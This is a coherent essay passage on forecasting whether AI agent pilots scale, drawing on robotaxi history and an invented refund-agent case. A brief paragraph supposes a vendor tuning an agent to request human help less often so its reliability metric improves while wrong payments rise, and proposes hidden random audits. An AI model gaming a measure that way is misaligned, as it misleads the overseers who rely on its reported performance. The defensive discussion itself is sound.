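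For cars, it helps to read what happened after each bad crash as well as before it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services arrived. His foot was not broken, so the case would be classed as minor in a count of injuries. But it is uncomfortably similar to Cruise's crash, in which the car also braked and then did the wrong thing.

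Publishing data hurts a company with bad results more than one with good results, so the decision to publish is informative. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes every contact Waymo's cars had in 6.1 million miles in the area around Phoenix where it ran driverless cars. It also includes the contacts that, according to simulation, would have happened if test drivers had not stepped in. Waymo had opened in one city at the time. National rules still require companies to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains, so crash rates can be calculated only for companies that volunteer their mileage. Waymo still refuses to say how often remote staff help its cars.

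Accepting liability is a similar signal, because the company loses its own money if the system fails. Tesla sold customers a product called Full Self-Driving while telling the government that it was a driver-assistance system, so the person in the driver's seat remained responsible and California's reporting rules did not apply. A software buyer can ask whether the vendor will cover the loss if the system makes a wrong payment, and up to what amount.

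### Seven cases as they looked at the time

In the table, + means the indicator pointed towards scaling on the date given, − means it pointed away, and ± means it was mixed. Brackets mark evidence that came out later, and an empty cell means there was no usable public figure. For vehicles, "average score" is miles per disengagement. The coding column relies mainly on Devin.

| Indicator | Waymo, Sept 2023 | Cruise, Sept 2023 | Tesla, Feb 2021 | Aurora, Feb 2021 | Fixed-route shuttles, Feb 2021 | Coding agents, Jan 2025 | Customer-service agents, mid-2026 |
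|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | + | + | + | | + | + | |
| Total miles or runs | + | + | + | − | | | |
| Average score | ± | + | − | − | − | − | + |
| Announcements and money | + | + | + | + | | + | |
| Held-out results | | | | | | − | ± |
| Time and cost per site | − | + | | | − | | |
| Human support | | (−) | − | − | − | − | |
| Failures of a new type | | | | | | | |
| Worst failures | + | − | − | | − | (−) | ± |
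| Liability and data | + | (−) | − | | | | |
| What happened | Open to all in 13 cities by October 2026 | Lost its permits in October 2023 and its funding in 2024 | No rides without a monitor until January 2026 | Driverless freight from April 2025, soon with an observer on board | Most pilots ended | Wide use, with people checking the output | Not yet known |

Several entries are judgement calls. For example, Tesla's + for miles is based on its customers' supervised driving, and the shuttles' − for average score is based on one maker, EasyMile, which drove 3.3 miles per disengagement in 2020.

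Every filled cell in the rows for demonstrations and announcements is a +, so those rows could not have helped anyone choose. More disturbingly, Cruise was ahead of Waymo on disengagements and launch speed on the figures available in September 2023. The damaging figure on Cruise's human support, 1.5 workers per car, appeared in November, and the doubts about its honesty arose after the crash.

One warning was public before the crash. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet. None of these incidents had caused a major injury, so a careful forecaster would have become less confident in Cruise without expecting it to collapse. Months after the crash, IDTechEx's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* (2024) still relied on averages. It counted one major injury in nearly four million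 driverless miles and concluded that robotaxis already caused fewer incidents than human drivers.

The row for new types of failure is empty because companies don't publish which of their failures were new types. They almost certainly have such lists, and a buyer running a pilot can keep one too, so the table is a poor guide to what a buyer can learn from its own pilot.

### Ten indicators and very few outcomes

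With so many indicators and so few cases, an indicator could match every outcome by chance. One no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. Among ten such indicators, if they were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27%. Severity has the best record in the table, but that record might look ordinary after another twenty cases.

The indicators are also not independent. Waymo's money paid for its miles, its engineers and the years of testing that produced results worth publishing. A car that needs less help is also cheaper to take to a new city. Adding up the plus signs would therefore count one advantage several times. A better test would record the same indicators at the start of a few dozen pilots, including unpublicized ones, and check the outcomes two years later.

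Any of the stronger indicators could become unreliable, as the disengagement count did, once companies know that buyers are watching it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. A vendor paid by the share of bills its agent handles alone could set the agent to ask for help less often. The support exponent would improve, but more wrong payments would go out. An office can protect itself by pairing each measure with one that gets worse when somebody games it. For the invoice agent, a clerk could recheck 50 randomly chosen bills a month that the agent handled alone, without telling the vendor which ones.

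## Writing a forecast for an agent pilot

To use indicators in a decision, someone has to turn them into a forecast, which is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. The event should be defined precisely enough that people who disagree about the pilot now will agree on that date whether it happened. Past forecasts about driverless taxis, even careful ones, were often not precise enough.

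### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped pioneer the training of models from human feedback, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. When the bets came due, he could find only one city that might qualify, Phoenix, and he lost.

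In 2023, Christiano thought 30% to 40% would have been right on the evidence he had in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and the three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars had thought even odds were crazy. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Christiano's 60% scores 0.36, while 35% would have scored 0.12 and 10% would have scored 0.01.

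The 10% forecast gets the best score, but one event isn't enough to show that it was the most sensible. Suppose the true chance was 35%. Over many such cases, always forecasting 35% would give an average score of 0.23, while always forecasting 10% or always forecasting 60% would give 0.29. That fits Christiano's view that the two errors were about equally bad. His dozen bets all depended on much the same event, so they don't count as independent tests.

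Someone then asked Christiano whether he would take even odds on July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median of about 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. To show how unstable the estimate was, he said he had first written two years and changed it within a minute.

### When did Waymo reach ten cities?

The new median fell at about the end of January 2026. On 24 February, Waymo began carrying riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten cities. But in the four new cities, it at first invited selected users of its app (TechCentral.ie, *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities*, 2026), so whether those cities count depends on what "available" means.

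| Who must be able to ride | San Jose | When Waymo reached ten areas |
|---|---|---|
| Invited riders are enough | Part of the San Francisco area, or separate | 24 February 2026 |
| Anyone with the app | Separate | 4 August 2026 |
| Anyone with the app | Part of the San Francisco area | 20 August 2026 |
| Anyone with the app, in cars that never use remote help | Either | Not yet |

Christiano's median was therefore about a month early if invited riders count, and more than six months early if they don't. Neither is a bad miss, since a median is only the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

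Forecasting sites differ on whether a service with restricted access counts. Manifold's *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve* counts a service with a waiting list, while Accrue's *Which cities will Waymo launch in by June 30* excludes any invitation-only service. At the end of February 2026, Waymo served 11 areas by Manifold's rule and six by Accrue's, with San Jose counted separately in both totals.

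There is a case for each rule. A service with a waiting list can be tiny, but Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from its list in Dallas before it opened to everyone there. A service open to everyone can still leave out most of a city. Byrom (2026), in *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers*, put the area open to all riders in Nashville at 60 square miles. Christiano gave a later median, 3.5 years (early 2027), for services that could handle more than half of a city's commutes, allowing for bad weather. Somebody would need to measure the commutes to score this forecast.

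The word "city" causes almost as much trouble. Manifold settled its question for the end of 2025 at six or seven metropolitan areas, while Brooks counted five cities. The official statistics count San Jose and San Francisco as separate metropolitan areas. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025) has unusually careful terms, which exclude cars with backup drivers and require riders to pay. Its organisers still had to add a ruling on San Jose six months after the question opened.

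Christiano could have won some of his bets if their terms had been loose. In July 2023, a reader could list eight cities where Cruise carried riders, had announced a service or seemed to be hiring. But most people in San Francisco still had to join a waiting list, and many of those admitted could ride only at night and in half of the city.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has checked his own predictions every January since he made them in 2018. He usually gives a date before which something will not happen. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major US cities before 2025, or in 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028.

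In his scorecard of 1 January 2026, Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of going from five cities to ten that year. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to beat his second date, which he called unlikely. Waymo reached ten cities in less than two months and 15 by mid-September, so it now has to grow a little more than threefold. That still means adding about 35 cities by the end of 2027, at more than twice the rate of 2026, so Brooks will probably be right that Waymo won't beat the date.

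His ten-city prediction was also correct, but it was easy to get right. A "not before 2025" prediction fails only if the event happens before 2025, so it would have been just as correct if Waymo had reached its tenth city in 2060. A buyer should ask for the probability that a pilot will scale by a given date.

By January 2026, 18 of the dates in Brooks's 2017 list of industry predictions had passed, and none of the predictions had come true. Waymo, however, had promised five new cities for 2026, and all five had public riders by 24 February. A company that already runs a service and names cities for the coming year deserves much more trust than one that promises its first product in several years.

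Crowds of forecasters have done fairly well over shorter periods, with errors in both directions. On a question that opened in March 2024, Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states* (2024), 31 forecasters gave a median of 4.1 states where anyone could use Waymo, and the answer was four. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open were too cautious. At the start of 2026, they gave a 42% chance that Waymo would serve 13 or fewer metropolitan areas at the end of 2027, but it had passed 13 by September 2026 and would have to withdraw from some areas to end 2027 at 13 or fewer.

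### Is driving a fair guide to agents?

The record of driverless cars would make a forecaster cautious about any pilot, but an office agent may not face the same difficulties.

People who expect agents to progress as slowly as self-driving can point to the damage errors can do, which Karpathy told Patel was "almost unbounded" in software. Karpathy also objected to the idea that self-driving took ten years, because he didn't think the work was finished.

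They can also point to how wrong informed people were about self-driving. In 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive*, Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalled being excited by the news because he believed large-scale commercial use was close. Eight years later Waymo's fleet was about 4,000 cars. In January 2025 the mood in the AI industry felt to Lee a lot like the mood around self-driving in 2018.

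Christiano partly agrees. He concluded from his lost bets that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than test scores suggest, and he expects the same gap throughout machine learning. He had made similar mistakes about other machine-learning systems before he worked in the field.

But he thinks driving doesn't show that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most minutes are easy and what matters most is not failing in the rare dangerous ones. A driver makes a long series of quick decisions without being able to check them first, whereas a programmer can run tests, think for an hour and try again.

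Agents also start with more knowledge than early driving systems had. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a summary of the interview with Patel, describes Karpathy's view that language models have learned what the things on a computer screen mean before anyone trains them to use a computer. A system without that background has to learn what a button is for while it learns the job. Karpathy still expected agents to need about a decade before they could do everything an employee does, because long tasks require many correct steps in a row.

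Agents are also cheaper to expand than self-driving cars, because another copy of an agent needs no cars, chargers or depots. An office agent can also use as much computing power as its owner will pay for, while a car's computer has to fit in the car and run off its battery.

Experience with self-driving cars is a poor guide to how soon an agent becomes useful to people who check its work, as coding assistants showed by spreading rapidly. It is a better guide to how long it takes before nobody needs to check the work. How closely a job resembles driving depends mostly on four properties.

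| Property | Robotaxi | Agent that edits a live customer database | Agent that handles refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Up to several deaths | Up to the loss of every record | Usually the price of one order |
| Ease of checking | Low, because the car acts within a second | Moderate, because tests catch some errors | High, because staff can compare the request with the order |
| Reversibility | None after a serious crash | Good with a recent backup, otherwise poor | Staff can pay a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, but can seldom recover a wrong payment |
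| Permission needed | State permits | The head of IT | The finance department |

An agent needs to be more reliable when its errors are costly or irreversible. If its work is easy to check, it can start sooner, but someone has to pay for the checks at every site. The need for permission can delay a system that already works.

The refund agent looks very different from a taxi when it handles one refund, but less so when many copies share an error. If an update made the agent wrongly approve 2% of requests, at an average of $60, then 40 offices with 2,500 requests a month each would together lose $120,000 in a month. The price of one order is therefore the right measure of cost only if someone would notice a repeated error quickly.

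### Forty offices and a refund agent

In this invented case, a company has 40 offices, each handling about 2,500 refund requests a month. An agent now decides refunds in two of them. The first office took six months from the start of preparation until the agent worked to the required standard, and the second took 4.2 months. The company's only launch team prepares one office at a time. On 1 January 2027, a manager asks whether the agent will spread to the other offices.

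"Will it scale?" can't be scored, so the forecaster writes a narrower question: on 31 December 2028, will the agent be working to the standard in at least ten of the 40 offices? The terms are:

1. An office counts only if the agent received every refund request there from 1 October to 31 December 2028. A trial with selected customers doesn't count.
2. Auditors recheck 600 of those requests, chosen at random, and find no more than 15 wrong decisions. A wrong refusal counts the same as a wrong payment.
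3. People spend no more than 40 hours on every 1,000 requests. This includes clerks, technicians and the vendor's own staff.
4. A new version of the agent counts, but another vendor's product does not. Two offices that merge count as one.
5. The head of internal audit, who has no part in the launches, decides any dispute.

The company's actual limit is 2% wrong decisions, or 12 in 600. The three extra errors allowed are for bad luck. An office with a true error rate of 2% would pass about five times in six, and one with a rate of 1% would nearly always pass.

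### How fast could the offices open?

The second office took 30% less time than the first. On the learning curve used earlier for Waymo's cities, each further doubling of the number of offices would cut the time per launch by 30%. The third office would take 3.4 months and the tenth 1.8. Offices three to ten would take about 19 months in total, which brings the total for offices two to ten to about 24 months, compared with 54 if every office took as long as the first.

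The deadline is two years from the start, but the first term requires an office to be running by 1 October 2028, after only 21 months. That leaves less than two months to spare in the schedule. If launches stopped getting faster and each took 4.2 months, the company would have only seven offices by that date.

Two launches are also very little evidence for a curve. If the second office was unusually easy and would normally have taken 5.1 months, offices two to ten would take 37 months in total, not 24. If it was unusually hard and would normally have taken three months, they would take 12 months.

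### From a base rate to a probability

The curve assumes that every launch succeeds, so the forecaster needs a base rate that includes the failures. The best source is the company's own history. If 12 earlier software tools reached two offices, and four of them reached ten within the next two years, the base rate is one in three. A company without such a record could start from the published rate of about one in four for specialised AI tools, but that figure measures whether a tool succeeded at all, not whether it spread to ten offices.

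The forecaster then looks at what the pilot has shown:

- **Human support.** Staff spent 125 hours a month when the agent handled 2,500 requests, and now spend 180 on 5,000. That is a fall from 50 hours per 1,000 requests to 36, and a support exponent of about 0.5, so help is growing more slowly than work.
- **Held-out results.** The first two offices volunteered, so the forecaster draws three others by lot and collects 900 of their old requests. The agent gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong and 12% of disputed ones, such as those about damaged goods. These are almost the same rates as in the pilot.
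- **Case mix.** Disputed requests are 5% of the total in the pilot offices but 25% in the other three. With that mix, the agent's overall error rate rises from about 1.6% to 3.8%.

The last result is a serious problem because an office with that error rate would pass the audit only about 6% of the time. The company could send all disputed requests to clerks, but at six minutes each, that would add 25 hours per 1,000 requests and exceed the limit on human support. To meet both requirements, the vendor has to cut errors on disputed requests from 12% to about 5%. Agents have improved fast enough to make that plausible within two years, but nobody has shown it yet.

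The forecaster can combine the evidence using odds. A probability of one in three is odds of 0.5. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster estimates how likely it would be in a pilot that will reach ten offices and in one that won't, then multiplies the odds by the first estimate divided by the second.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the pilot will scale | Chance of seeing it if it won't | Ratio |
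|---|---|---|---|
| The second launch was 30% faster | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Human support grows more slowly than the work | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Error rates for each type hold at new offices | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| The new mix pushes errors above the limit | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

These percentages are judgements. The forecaster can check them against any records the company kept on its 12 earlier tools. The faster second launch is only weak evidence that the pilot will scale, because most projects speed up after the first site, including many that later stall.

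Multiplying 0.5 by all four ratios gives odds of 0.70, or a probability of 41%. That is probably too high, because the method treats the pieces of evidence as independent. One skilled launch team could explain both the faster launch and the fall in human support. If the three favourable results together only double the odds, they cancel the unfavourable evidence about the mix, and the forecast returns to 33%.

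The base rate is also uncertain. The two methods give 20% and 26% if it is one in five, and 50% and 58% if it is one in two. A reasonable forecast is 35%, with a range of 20% to 60%.

A single probability doesn't distinguish nine offices from none, so the forecaster should also assign a probability to each possible number of offices.

| Offices that meet the terms on 31 December 2028 | Probability |
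|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 15% |
| 3 to 5 | 20% |
| 6 to 9 | 30% |
| 10 to 15 | 28% |
| 16 or more | 7% |

This forecast's middle estimate is about seven offices, the number the company would reach if its launches stopped getting faster. More than about ten would probably require a second launch team. At these odds, paying in advance for all 40 offices would be unwise, but opening a third office may well be worth the money, partly for what the company would learn.

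### What would change the estimate

The forecaster writes down in advance which observations would change the forecast, and by roughly how much. Otherwise it is easy to explain away each disappointing result.

| Observation | New probability of ten offices |
|---|---|
| The third office meets the standard within four months | 45% |
| The third office takes longer than four months | 20% |
| Errors on new disputed requests fall below 5% | 55% |
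| The third office needs more than 40 hours of help per 1,000 requests | 20% |
| The company pays for a second launch team | 50% |
| A costly error comes back after the vendor said it was fixed | 15% |

Each figure holds only if nothing else changes, so the forecaster can't simply add up the effects when two of these changes happen together. For example, a second launch team would help with the schedule but not with disputed requests.

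The first two rows can also be used to check the arithmetic, because the average of their new estimates, weighted by probability, should equal today's forecast. If the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the third office will be ready within four months, that average is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 20% = 35%. If it had been 45%, the forecaster would already be expecting good news and should raise today's forecast to match.

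The company can score the 60% forecast for the third office in May 2027 instead of waiting until 2029. The forecaster could make similar short-term forecasts about the hours of help in March, the next audit and the vendor's next version. A dozen forecasts about different events would show much more about the forecaster's judgement than a dozen about the same ten cities.
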